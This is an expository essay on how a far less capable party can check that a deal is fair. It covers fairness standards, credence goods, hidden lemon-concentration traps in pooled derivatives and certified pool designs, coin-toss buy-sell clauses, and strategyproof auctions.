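# Agreements whose fairness a much less capable party can check

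## What it means for a weaker party to check that a deal is fair

In many negotiations, one side (the stronger party) reasons, computes or predicts much better than the other (the weaker party). Examples include a mechanic bargaining with a driver, an investment bank with a small pension fund, and an AI system with its user. The weaker party may sign a bad deal and never find out, because spotting the problem takes the ability it lacks. What it can do about this depends on which properties of the deal are checkable, meaning that the weaker party can confirm them with its own knowledge and computing power. Whether fairness is checkable depends heavily on what "fair" means.

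Suppose a workshop sells a farmer a machine for 95. Supplying the machine costs the workshop 60, and having it is worth 100 to the farmer. A party's outside option is what it would have without a deal. Here, the workshop would keep its 60 and the farmer would keep his money. Economists measure gains relative to the outside option, so the farmer gains 5 (100 minus 95) and the workshop gains 35 (95 minus 60). The total gain, 40, is called the surplus. The price determines how the surplus is divided but doesn't change its size. A deal is individually rational for a party if it leaves that party at least as well off as its outside option, so any price from 60 to 100 is individually rational for both.

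An outside option can be worth more than nothing. If a rival sells the same machine for 90, the farmer can gain 10 by buying there instead, so a price of 95 is no longer individually rational for him. He can check this only if he knows about the rival.

Is 95 a fair price? At least four standards are in use, and they come apart:

1. No worse than no deal: the weaker party does at least as well as its outside option.
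2. A reasonable share: the weaker party gets a decent part of the surplus.
3. Equal ability: the terms are the ones an equally able bargainer would have got in the weaker party's place.
4. Nothing hidden: the deal contains no harmful term, defect or pattern that the weaker party has missed.

If the workshop has no rival, paying 95 leaves the farmer 5 better off than no deal. The price does badly when judged by how the surplus is split, since the farmer gets an eighth and the workshop gets the rest. The three numbers are not enough to tell whether a shrewder farmer would have paid less, or whether the machine has a cracked shaft.

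### What the buyer has to know

To compare the deal with no deal, the farmer needs to know how much the machine is worth to him and what his outside option is. He doesn't need to know anything about the workshop, which makes this the easiest standard for a weaker party to apply. But the comparison is only as accurate as his estimate of the machine's value. If the machine has a defect that lowers its true value to 90, he has lost 5 on a purchase that looked like a gain of 5.

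To judge how the surplus is shared, the farmer also needs to know the workshop's cost, which he usually cannot see. If the cost were 90 instead of 60, the surplus would be 10, and the same price of 95 would split it evenly. The farmer cannot tell the two cases apart, because in both he pays 95 and gains 5.

People can disagree about which split is fair even when they know all the numbers. An equal split would put the price at 80. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the terms that maximise the product of the two parties' gains over their no-deal positions, which is (100 − p)(p − 60) for a price p. If each side values every unit of money equally, that also gives 80, where the product is 400; at 95 it is 175. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) raises a difficulty for both rules. A traveller whose hotel room has just been burgled needs cash and will sell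 her phone for as little as $100, though with more time she might have got $1,000. Nash's rule measures the gains from her desperate position. Anyone who can worsen the other side's no-deal position can therefore shift the "fair" split in their own favour.

Shares can also mislead in the other direction. The same entry considers a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus, and an equal-split rule makes the water seller the victim, which hardly anyone believes. An exact split also works poorly as an everyday test. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, gives the example of his own bus commute. The fare stays the same, but the ride is worth more to him on some days than on others, so on most days one side gets more than its exact share, and often nobody can say which side. "Reasonable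 share" is better read as a minimum or a range than as an exact amount.

The equal-ability standard is close to the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's account of a fair price, which Ferguson reports as the price that an "informed and unpressured" buyer and seller would settle on in a moderately idealised market. To apply it, the farmer needs to know what capable buyers pay for similar machines. For a standard product, asking around may be enough. In John Locke's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a ship's captain in distress must pay 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100, and the going rate alone is enough to show that the price is unfair. A one-off deal has no going rate, so the farmer has to imagine a negotiation that never took place. If every buyer is equally outmatched, the going rate doesn't help either, because it already includes the stronger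 party's advantage.

This standard also faces an objection of principle. Acquiring information takes effort, and Ferguson argues that people who invest in it may be entitled to a return. A mechanic who charges for twenty years of experience has not cheated anyone. That seems right, so "what an equal would have got" probably overstates what the weaker party is owed, at least where the stronger party earned its advantage, though this argument does not justify deception.

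Ruling out hidden harm is the hardest of the four, because the farmer has to establish that something is absent. He must know every term and every relevant feature of the machine, and understand their consequences.

A stronger party can report its findings honestly and still set prices that leave the weaker party no better off. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) models a single expert who sets his prices, chooses a diagnostic test and reports the result to a client. Suppose the client's fault is either minor, costing her 100 if she leaves it alone, or serious, costing her 400. When the expert has to report truthfully, he maximizes his profit by running a test that reveals everything and charging 100 for the minor repair and 400 for the major one. The client learns what is wrong and buys the right repair, but she ends up no better off than if she had lived with the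 fault. As long as the expert controls the prices, stricter monitoring of what he discloses generally does not benefit her.

### Missing facts and limited reasoning

The farmer doesn't know the workshop's cost, but somebody could show him the accounts. A weaker party can also have all the facts and be unable to work out what they imply, in which case more disclosure does not help.

Factoring whole numbers is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, use the numbers 7019 and 5683. Multiplying them takes a minute with pen and paper and gives 39888977. Finding the factors from 39888977 is much harder, and a person who tries the primes in order will get through more than 700 of them before one divides evenly. But if someone proposes 7019 and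 5683, a single multiplication confirms the answer. The person searching has all the necessary information from the start, since the number determines its factors.

A computer can factor an eight-digit number quickly, but the difficulty grows very fast with length. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) gives an indication of the current limit, reporting that in September 2026 an engineer at the AI company Anthropic used its Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number by coordinating computing capacity, not by finding a new algorithm. Rumours of a fundamentally faster method followed in November, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. People believe factoring is hard because long effort has failed to produce a fast method, but no one has proved it. If that belief turned out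 to be false, the general point would probably still hold. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) cites strong evidence that factoring is not among the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check, so a fast way to factor would not by itself provide a fast way to solve those.

A buyer can read every word of a contract and still have no idea what it is worth. Arora and colleagues imagine a financial product with a 1,000-digit number printed in its terms. It pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of that number's factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying two primes knows the factors and can estimate the odds, but the buyer has no practical way to factor the number. Nobody sells this product, but the same paper argues that sellers could rig ordinary-looking derivatives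 in ways that no buyer can feasibly detect.

Standard accounts of knowledge rule out this kind of ignorance. As Aaronson explains, they assume that anyone who knows certain facts also knows everything that follows from them, which philosophers call logical omniscience. He proposes instead that knowledge is partly a matter of having a method that answers a whole family of questions in reasonable time. Someone can have a fast method for multiplying numbers but none for factoring them. Similarly, a client can know a contract by heart but have no workable method for telling how it will affect her.

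The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) studies people looking for patterns in things they already know. Picking the 13 most useful explanatory variables out of 100 by trying every combination would take about 7 × 10^15 regressions, or more than twenty-two years at ten million a second. The paper proves that the general problem belongs to a class for which no efficient method is known. It also gives the everyday example of the wheeled suitcase. Everyone knew about wheels and suitcases, but combining them took originality, and people need no expertise to see that the result is good.

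So a party that could never have found an answer can sometimes check one that somebody else supplies. The pair 7019 and 5683 is a small example of a certificate, a short piece of evidence that makes a claim easy to check even if the claim was hard to establish. The problem for the weaker party is that a stronger party has good reason to supply certificates for a deal's good features but no reason to point out the bad ones.

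### When a check can happen

Some checks are possible before signing. The economist Phillip Nelson used the term "search qualities" for those a buyer can establish by inspecting a product before purchase, and his *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives the style of a dress as an example. He used "experience qualities" for those the buyer learns only by using the product, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. The farmer can see how big the machine is before he pays, but he won't learn how well it works in wet soil until the autumn.

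A check made after a deal has been carried out cannot undo it, so the check mostly affects what happens next. For experience qualities, which buyers learn about by using a product, Nelson identifies the buyer's main power as the choice of whether to buy the brand again. That power constrains a seller of tuna, but it only weakly constrains someone selling a house, who is unlikely to sell to the same buyer again.

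Other facts show up only over many deals. Suppose honest mechanics recommend a major repair for 20 cars in every 100, and one garage recommends it for 40. A driver with one car can't tell from a single recommendation whether the garage is honest, but a company that has sent it 100 cars has strong evidence that something is wrong, since chance alone would rarely move the count more than about 8 either side of 20. But the company needs to know the honest rate, and its cars must be much like everyone else's, so this check also depends on facts that someone has to supply.

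Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a class to Nelson's scheme that they called credence goods. A credence good is a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one needed. The standard cases are medical treatment and repairs, where the seller both diagnoses the problem and sells the cure. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can usually judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. If a garage replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment, the car runs perfectly and the driver is satisfied. People often fail to notice that they got a worse deal than they could have, and in this case the working car gives the driver no sign of it.

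The boundaries between these classes can shift. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the folk advice that a driver whose mechanic replaces a part should ask him to put the old one in the trunk. The old part is evidence that he did replace something, so he cannot easily bill for work he never did. If the driver can recognise a worn part, she can also tell whether the replacement was needed, which she could not have checked otherwise. The same repair can therefore be a credence good for most drivers and an ordinary purchase for a retired mechanic. As the gap in ability widens, more of what the stronger party sells becomes a credence good to the weaker one.

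### Fair terms and kept promises

A fair deal may still be broken. The workshop and the farmer could settle on 80, with nothing hidden, and the workshop could then deliver late or not at all. Whether the farmer can enforce the deal is a separate question from whether he could check its terms. Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish what a customer can observe from what the customer can verify, meaning prove to a court. The farmer may know that the machine failed in its first week but have only his own word as evidence. Courts will generally enforce a price of 95 as readily as a price of 80, so reliable enforcement protects a weaker party that has checked the terms, but it also binds one that signed without understanding them.

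## When checking is computationally infeasible, and how a fixed form restores it

According to Arora and colleagues, a seller could rig ordinary-looking derivatives by hiding bad assets in the sets of loan pools that make them up. Their proof that buyers cannot detect the rigging assumes that a certain search problem is hard. The buyers in their model see every product on offer and know all the relevant odds, and lack only the computing power to find the pattern in which the seller has arranged his assets.

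### Why pooling is supposed to protect the buyer

Economists use "lemon" to mean a good that looks sound but is defective. In George Akerlof's 1970 example, which Arora and colleagues retell, a working used car is worth $1,000 and one car in five is a worthless lemon. Sellers know which cars are lemons and buyers don't, so a buyer will pay at most $800. The owner of a working car will therefore sell only if she values it at least $200 less than the buyer does, and this required $200 gap is the lemon cost.

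Pooling can shrink the gap. Suppose a bank holds 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million unless the borrower defaults. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million that comes in, called the senior tranche, and keeps the rest. This is a simple collateralized debt obligation (CDO). If borrowers default independently with probability 10%, the chance of more than 20 defaults is below one in a thousand. If the bank secretly knows that the true rate is 15%, the whole portfolio is worth $5 million less than the buyer thinks, but the senior tranche is worth only about $150,000 less. The economist Peter DeMarzo proved a general version of this in 2005. If the seller puts all the assets into a single pool, the lemon cost goes to zero on average as the number of assets grows.

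A large bank sells many pools, however, so it also chooses which asset goes into which pool. DeMarzo's seller had no such choice.

### How a seller gains by concentrating lemons

In Arora and colleagues' model, the seller holds assets in N classes, such as loans in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Each asset in a good class defaults with probability 1/2, and every asset in a lemon class defaults. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but the buyer knows only how many there might be. The seller builds M pools, each with D assets from D different classes. A pool pays a fixed sum if the number of defaults stays within a threshold, and nothing otherwise.

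A pool of 100 assets might pay nothing if more than 60 default. Without lemons, about 50 will default, give or take 5, and the chance of no payment is about 2%. If ten of the assets are lemons, the pool pays nothing whenever more than 50 of the other 90 default, which happens about 12% of the time. With twenty lemons the chance is 46%, and with thirty it is 86%. The second and third batches of ten each raise the chance far more than the first, so a seller who wants pools to fail should put his lemons together.

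Suppose the seller has 1,000 classes of ten assets each, which fill 100 such pools, and 30 of the classes, or 300 assets, are lemons. If he puts three lemons in every pool, between three and four pools fail on average. If he puts thirty in each of ten pools and none in the others, about ten fail. The assets are the same in both cases, and so is the price if buyers don't notice how the lemons are distributed. The seller keeps whatever the assets earn beyond what the pools pay out, so he profits from the extra failures.

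Arora and colleagues compare this to an election. If n people vote at random, a bloc of roughly √n voters has a good chance of swinging the result. A fairly small number of lemons can swing a pool for the same reason.

### Why a real buyer cannot find the trap

The arrangement can be drawn as a graph, with one row of points for the pools, another for the classes, and a line joining each pool to every class it draws on. Concentrating the lemons creates a dense subgraph, a set of pools and classes with many more lines between them than chance would produce. This is a planted trap, a pattern that the stronger party hides in a complex deal to lower the deal's value and that the weaker party cannot feasibly find.

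The seller in the example above hid his trap poorly. Two of his ordinary pools have about 10 classes in common, but two of the trapped ones have about 35, and a computer can compare all 4,950 pairs of pools almost instantly. A careful seller makes the trap larger and sparser by giving each trapped pool only a modest excess of lemons, on the order of √D, and drawing them from so many lemon classes that two trapped pools rarely overlap by much. Arora and colleagues also consider more sophisticated tests, such as counting closed loops of four lines, and identify a range of trap sizes that defeats every method they know.

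A buyer with unlimited computing power would still find the trap by checking every set of classes of the right size to see whether any group of pools draws on it too heavily. He wouldn't need to know which classes are lemons. Arora and colleagues prove that a random arrangement almost never contains such a dense patch, so finding one is strong evidence of tampering. But even the small example, with 30 classes chosen out of 1,000, has about 2 × 10^57 sets to check.

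The slowness of this search doesn't rule out a shortcut, so the theorem needs an assumption. Consider two ways of building the graph:

- **Honest:** every pool picks D classes at random.
- **Rigged:** the seller secretly picks m pools and 2n classes. Each of those pools takes d of its D assets from the secret classes and the rest at random.

The densest-subgraph assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing, if the trap's size is within certain limits. (A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.) The main limit is that (md²/n)² must be much smaller than MD²/N. Up to constant factors, the left side is the number of extra four-line loops the trap creates, and the right side is the random variation in the number of such loops.

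This assumes that the buyer's problem is hard on average, not only in the worst case. Princeton CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post about the result, described the problem as NP-complete, which would place it among the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check. But an NP-complete problem can still be easy in typical cases. Boaz Barak, one of the paper's authors, replied under the post that they assume hardness on average. That is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. If the assumption is true, though, it applies to exactly the graphs that a seller would build.

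### What the trap costs

The number of lemon classes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2n. To compare products, Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost as the expected payout with no lemons minus the expected payout when there are 2n lemon classes and the seller has placed them to do the most harm. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Product | Lemon cost without a trap | Lemon cost with a trap |
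|---|---|---|
| Assets sold directly | n | does not apply |
| Pools that pay all or nothing | n · N/(M√D), less than n | n · √(N/M), more than n |
| Pools whose payment falls gradually | n · N/(MD) | n · √(N/(MD)) |
| A pool of all-or-nothing pools | close to 0 | N/4 |
| A pool of gradual pools | close to 0 | n · √(N/(MD)) |

For example, suppose there are 25 asset classes for every pool and 10,000 assets in each pool. By these formulas, the lemon cost of the all-or-nothing pools is 0.25n without a trap and 5n with one. The lemon cost of the gradual pools is 0.0025n without a trap and 0.05n with one.

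An all-or-nothing pool can cost buyers more than the lemons themselves, because a few extra defaults cancel the payment on a whole pool of mostly good assets. In a gradual pool, each default costs the buyer at most the value of one asset, so the total can't exceed n. Smooth payment terms therefore limit the damage even if the buyer can check nothing. The worst case in the table is the pool of all-or-nothing pools, where, with a well-chosen threshold, the trap almost certainly wipes out the entire payment of N/4.

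Buyers who know about traps will pay less for every product, which hurts honest sellers. Arora and colleagues work through a case in which a tenth of the classes are lemons and the seller values a dollar of assets at 90 cents because he needs cash. His loss, as a share of what the portfolio would be worth without lemons, is about 6.2% if he sells the assets directly and 1% if he uses a single well-designed pool. If he uses many pools, the loss is 2.3% when buyers have unlimited computing power and 8.5% when they don't, given some assumed figures for the range of payouts. Selling nothing would cost him 9%, so the danger of traps removes nearly all the benefit of trading.

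### Proving that there is no trap

Anyone who knows where a trap is can prove it exists by naming the pools and the classes, and the buyer can check by counting the lines between them. An honest seller who wanted to prove there is no trap would have to rule out every combination, and nobody knows a short way to do that. A used-car dealer can offer a warranty or show repair records, but this seller has no direct equivalent.

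According to Barak's comments on the Princeton CITP post, for certain sizes some graphs without a dense subgraph have no short proof of that fact, assuming NP ≠ coNP. NP ≠ coNP is the conjecture that there is sometimes no short proof that a problem has no solution, even when any solution would be easy to check. The conjecture concerns written proofs that the buyer reads, not proof systems in which the buyer can question the seller.

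Buyers can sometimes detect a trap after losses occur. In the basic model, every asset in a lemon class defaults, which almost never happens to a large good class, so buyers can then identify the lemon classes and see where the seller put them. If the threshold is high enough that honest pools almost never fail, the failed pools are also evidence of a trap.

A seller can avoid both problems by setting a threshold that honest pools sometimes miss and using lemons that resemble good assets. Arora and colleagues suggest good classes with default rates from 20% to 80% and lemon classes with rates from 50% to 80%. The lemons are worse on average (65% against 50%), but half of the good classes fall in the same range as the lemons. The evidence that traps stay hidden after losses is weaker than the main theorem because it rests on a separate assumption about a modified graph, in which buyers may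 be able to tell that a trap exists but cannot locate it.

Disappointing returns alone are weak evidence of cheating, because the seller can blame bad luck or a bad model. Arora and colleagues cite earlier research in which sophisticated banks' valuations of the same product differed by 17%. They also consider a contract clause that fines the seller if anyone finds a dense subgraph, but a seller who has to satisfy many constraints might create one by accident. If the fine is only a refund of the price, a buyer who finds the subgraph first can wait to see how the assets perform before deciding whether to cancel.

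### A prescribed arrangement

In *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, Zuckerman (2019) proposed fixing the arrangement in advance. The seller must use a particular published graph but can choose which asset goes in each position. The buyer only has to check that the pools match the graph, which is easy. This protects the buyer if the graph has no dense subgraphs, because then the seller has nowhere to concentrate the lemons.

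Zuckerman uses expanders, graphs that connect every small set of assets to many different pools. Suppose each asset appears in d pools. Then ℓ assets together appear in at most dℓ different pools, and they reach that maximum only when no two of them share a pool. In Zuckerman's graphs, any set of ℓ assets, up to some maximum size, appears in at least (d − Δ)ℓ different pools, where Δ is small compared with d.

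It follows that most of those pools contain exactly one asset from the set. The set has dℓ lines leaving it. If we count one line for each pool reached, at most Δℓ lines remain, so at most Δℓ pools can contain more than one asset from the set. At least (d − 2Δ)ℓ pools therefore contain exactly one. If d is 100 and Δ is 5, any ten lemons reach at least 950 pools, and at least 900 of those contain a single lemon.

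Most of the damage therefore comes from pools with one lemon, and the number of these pools is about the same however the seller places his lemons. Each of the ℓ lemons sits in d pools, so the damage is at most dℓδ, where δ is the difference in expected value between a good asset and a lemon. Zuckerman proves that moving the lemons around can change the total expected value of any tranche by at most 2Δ/d times dℓδ, or a tenth of dℓδ in the example. He calls a set of products with a small limit on this change a pseudorandom derivative family, because the worst placement does little more harm than a random one.

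The buyer still bears the losses that lemons would cause if an honest seller placed them at random. If every asset is a lemon, the guarantee holds perfectly because placement makes no difference, but the pools are nearly worthless. The prescribed graph also doesn't stop a seller from misdescribing an asset.

The seller could instead shuffle the assets, since almost every random graph is an excellent expander, but there is no known efficient way to certify that a given one is. He could shuffle with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, applied to the current time. But he could try many timestamps, or rename the assets, and keep the result that suits him best. Unlike Zuckerman's graph, a shuffle always leaves some chance of an unfair arrangement. The difference may be small in practice, since bad shuffles are so rare that the seller would need an enormous number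 of attempts to find one. His chances would be even lower if he didn't control the randomness. Arora and colleagues suggest taking it from a trusted public authority, and a reader of the Princeton post suggested that the buyer and seller generate it together.

These alternatives matter because Zuckerman's guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With a million assets, a million pools and each asset in 100 pools, his formula for graphs that people know how to construct improves on the trivial bound only when there is a single lemon, and the position of a single lemon makes no difference. The graphs may perform much better than the formula guarantees, but the proof becomes useful only for far larger markets.

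### How well the models fit real products

Arora and colleagues can use very simple assets, such as independent coin flips, because if pricing is infeasible in a simple case, it is also infeasible in any richer model that includes that case. They show the same results hold under a Gaussian copula, a standard industry model of correlated defaults.

A guarantee of safety, by contrast, covers only the assets it describes. Zuckerman therefore allows for common shocks such as a recession or a fall in house prices, as long as the assets are independent once those shocks are taken into account. He also requires good assets to be at least as likely as lemons to exceed any given payout, though a weaker bound holds without this condition. His proof doesn't cover good assets with different risk profiles, assets that appear in unequal numbers of pools, or pools of pools. The last gap matters most, because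 pools of pools do worst in the table.

Size is also a problem for the hardness result. Keith Irwin, commenting on the Princeton post, pointed out that a problem can become infeasible as it grows while the cases people meet in practice remain easy, and that buyers might manage with an approximate price. Barak agreed that he and his co-authors had not studied real derivatives, but argued that real-world complexity should only make the buyer's task harder. That seems only partly right, because the small trap described earlier is easy to find by comparing pairs of pools. The sizes that Arora and colleagues use to illustrate pools of pools are also borderline under their own assumption. Its main condition requires the left side to be much smaller than the right, but with these sizes both sides are N^0.4, apart from constants.

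Real buyers, however, checked much less carefully than the theorem allows. Barak noted that in practice people estimated values by simulating random outcomes, which misses planted traps, and didn't run the best available search algorithms.

None of this shows that any bank has planted such a trap. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with an investor betting against mortgages to choose particularly bad ones for a product called Abacus, whose buyers lost almost $1 billion. The alleged wrong was hiding how the assets had been chosen, which doesn't depend on any hard computation.

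### Whether the hardness assumption still stands

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the shorter version of the paper, warned that the assumption was less standard than P ≠ NP and might be false. The best-studied related problem is planted clique, in which someone hides in a random graph a group of points that are all joined to one another. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) describes the gap between what can be detected at all and what can feasibly be detected. Its figures imply that, in a graph with a million points, exhaustive search can detect a hidden group of just over 40, while the known fast methods need a group of roughly 1,000.

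That gap has survived decades of work. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, November 2026) builds an encryption scheme that relies on the problem still being hard, along with a second assumption. The paper also reports a proof that one broad class of algorithms, based on low-degree polynomials, fails on a close relative of the pool-and-class problem. But no one has shown that this relative must be hard if planted clique is. Variants can also be much easier than the original. The paper mentions an earlier encryption scheme, inspired by planted cliques in a modified random graph, that other researchers broke with a polynomial-time attack.

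Events in late 2026 are a reason for more caution. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lists several central hardness hypotheses that researchers using AI systems refuted within weeks. One was the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

These refutations don't give buyers a way to find traps. The new 3-SAT algorithm is still far from polynomial time, and results derived from the old hypothesis may still be true (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm searches exhaustively on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

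Still, people believed those hypotheses largely because long effort had failed to refute them, and much of the case for the densest-subgraph assumption rests on the same kind of evidence. All the refutations listed in the hyperclique paper used algebraic algorithms. The proofs that support the hardness of planted problems cover only restricted classes of algorithm, and some algebraic methods fall outside those classes. So the assumption has not been refuted, but it deserves less confidence than it did a year earlier.

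If a new algorithm broke the hardness assumption, buyers who had the algorithm could inspect the pools themselves. If only the stronger party had it, the weaker party would be no better off than before. Zuckerman's guarantee would hold either way, because his proof doesn't assume that any problem is hard.

### Using a form that someone has already proved safe

Zuckerman suggests that sellers might adopt the prescribed graph voluntarily, because they would attract buyers and give up little. That works only if buyers pay less for products that don't use the graph. Buyers who have never heard of planted traps won't, so a regulator might have to require the graph. Either way, buyers need to see the whole set of pools, because a single pool reveals almost nothing about the pattern. Arora and colleagues note that the derivatives market lacked this transparency.

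The same idea applies beyond finance. Someone designs a form of deal that leaves the stronger party only a few choices, and proves once that no way of making those choices can do much harm. After that, a weaker party only has to check that its own deal has the right form. It doesn't need to understand the proof, but it needs good reason to believe that competent people have checked it. Everyone who uses the form can rely on the same check, so a large group of weak parties can have the proof examined much more thoroughly than any one of them could alone.

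This carries over only partly to ordinary contracts. A tenant can compare a lease word for word with a standard one published by a tenants' association, even if she can't foresee what every clause would do. But nobody has proved a theorem about the standard lease, because the harm it should prevent has no exact definition. Its drafters relied on experience, which may not have prepared them for a landlord much better than they were at finding loopholes. A lease also leaves blanks for the rent and the condition of the flat, and these can matter more to the tenant than the standard clauses. By contrast, Zuckerman's seller fills in only the positions of his assets, and the proof covers every way of doing so.

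## Procedures whose safety is visible from their rules

In cut-and-choose, one person cuts a cake into two pieces and the other chooses a piece. If the cutter makes two pieces that she values equally, she gets half the cake by her own valuation, however clever the chooser is. The chooser takes the piece he likes better, so he gets at least half by his. Both people can work out these guarantees from the rules, whereas a buyer of Zuckerman's derivatives has to trust that someone competent has examined the proof.

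Half is only a minimum, though. Suppose two heirs divide a farm with 10 acres of woodland and 10 acres of pasture. The cutter values every acre equally, and the chooser cares only about pasture. If the cutter puts five acres of each into both pieces, she gets half. If she knows the chooser's tastes, she can put 5.1 acres of pasture in one piece and everything else in the other. He takes the 5.1 acres, which is 51% of what he values, and she keeps 14.9 of the 20 acres. Neither envies the other, but the cutter gets most of the gain because she knew his tastes. The economist Vincent Crawford, who analysed the procedure in the 1970s, suggested auctioning the role of cutter to make the result more equitable.

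### When only one side knows what the asset is worth

The cutter's guarantee depends on how accurately she values what she is dividing. Many business partnerships use a version of cut-and-choose called a buy-sell clause, also known as a shotgun clause or Texas shootout. One partner names a price, and the other must either buy the first partner's share or sell their own at that price. The US judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that this "keeps the first mover honest". The clause discourages a deliberately unfair price, but it doesn't protect a partner who names a bad price out of ignorance.

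Suppose two equal partners own a firm that is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60, and only one of them knows which. The uninformed partner names a price of 40 for a half share, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. If the firm is worth 100, he buys her half, and she gets 40 instead of a fair 50. If it is worth 60, he sells her his half, and she gets a firm worth 60 minus the 40 she paid, which leaves her with 20 instead of a fair 30.

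No other price would help her on average. If the firm is worth V and she names p, an informed partner leaves her with V/2 − |V/2 − p|, which is half the firm's value minus the error in her price. He gets half plus the same error. If she named 30 instead of 40, she would get her full half if the firm is worth 60 but fall 20 short if it is worth 100. She gets 30 on average at any price from 30 to 50, while a fair share would average 40.

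### Letting a coin decide

Now let the informed partner name the price, and let the uninformed partner toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. If she buys, she has V − p. If she sells, she has p. Her expected result is

½(V − p) + ½p = V/2,

which is exactly half the firm, whatever p is. The table gives her results for three prices.

| Price for a half share | Firm worth 100: she buys / sells | Firm worth 60: she buys / sells |
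|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 50 |
| 40 | 60 / 40 | 20 / 40 |
| 10 | 90 / 10 | 50 / 10 |

In every row, the two results average 50 if the firm is worth 100 and 30 if it is worth 60. She doesn't need to know V, judge whether p is reasonable, or understand why her partner chose it. Landeo and Spier (2013) report in *Shotguns and Deadlocks* that the economist John Morgan proposed this arrangement in 2003, with an arbitrator tossing the coin.

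The informed partner also expects V/2 whatever value he names, so he has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. If he dislikes risk even slightly, he has a reason to name the true value of a half share, because both partners then get exactly half for certain.

Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, show that when stakes are unequal, the uninformed partner should buy with a probability equal to her own stake instead of tossing a fair coin. If she owns 99% and tosses a fair coin, her partner gains by naming a very low price. Half the time he buys her 99% cheaply, and the other half he is underpaid for only his 1%.

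The guarantee depends on several other conditions:

- **Cash.** She must be able to pay if the coin tells her to buy. If she can raise only 25, her partner can name 26 for a half share worth 50, and she has to sell.
- **Tolerance of risk.** Her result is half the firm plus or minus the error in the price. At a price of zero, she gets either the whole firm or nothing. A rich partner could use that prospect to push her into settling for 35 beforehand. If the rules limit the price to between 30 and 50, she can never end up more than 20 away from a fair half.
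- **An unpredictable coin.** Her partner must name the price before the toss and have no way to foresee or influence the result.
- **Equal ability to run the firm.** If the firm is worth 100 in his hands and 80 in hers, she expects 40, which is half of what it is worth to her. She gets no share of the extra value that he could create, and half the time the firm goes to the less able owner.

### Why partners avoid buy-sell offers

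Most partnership agreements make the buy-sell procedure optional, and partners rarely use it. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of real-estate investment trusts in which all 33 respondents had such clauses and 82% said the clauses were rarely or never used. They also describe how the brewer Carlsberg, which shared a Russian joint venture with Scottish & Newcastle, joined a bid for all of Scottish & Newcastle instead of triggering the clause.

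Their model explains why. When a firm would be worth more under one owner, a partner who makes an ordinary take-it-or-leave-it offer can try to capture most of that gain, but a buy-sell offer gives much of it away. The model predicts that an uninformed partner never volunteers a buy-sell offer, and that an equally able informed partner makes one, if at all, only when the firm's value is in a middle range.

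Brooks and colleagues tested this with 116 students, who played partners in a firm worth 150 or 400 under joint ownership and 100 more under a single owner. Uninformed partners made ordinary offers 84% of the time, while informed partners did so 62% of the time when the firm's value was low and 72% when it was high. Many ordinary offers failed, and when an uninformed partner made an offer for a high-value firm, the partners stayed in joint ownership 51% of the time.

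The students who received buy-sell offers from informed partners bought 85% of the time when the firm's value was low and 23% when it was high, so they were not choosing at random. Predictable choices are risky because an informed partner who expects the other to buy can name a price slightly above the true one. A coin toss therefore protects the weaker party more reliably if the rules require it.

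Landeo and Spier argue that a court dissolving a deadlocked firm should order the better-informed owner to name a price and let the other owner choose whether to buy or sell at that price. In their laboratory experiment, this produced equitable results, while making the less-informed owner name the price produced inequitable ones. Someone still has to identify which owner knows more, and the weaker party may not be able to prove that the other does.

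### Auctions in which honesty is safe

With the coin toss, the stronger party's price doesn't affect the expected split. Other procedures protect participants by making it safe for them to act on what they really want. In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' choices into an outcome. A mechanism is strategyproof if participants can never gain by misreporting what they want.

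The standard example is the sealed second-price auction. Everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a machine at 100 and considers bidding 110 instead of 100. If the best rival bid is 90, she wins and pays 90 either way. If it is 120, she loses either way. The higher bid changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 100 and 110, and then she pays more than the machine is worth to her. She also can't gain by bidding less than 100, for a similar reason.

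In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily and bidders drop out until one is left, who buys at the current price. Choosing when to drop out amounts to choosing a bid, so in theory the auction is equivalent to a second-price sealed-bid auction, but people find the clock auction much easier. Li (2017) formalized this difference in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if, at the first point where honest play and a deviation differ, the worst possible result of honest play is at least as good as the best possible result of deviating.

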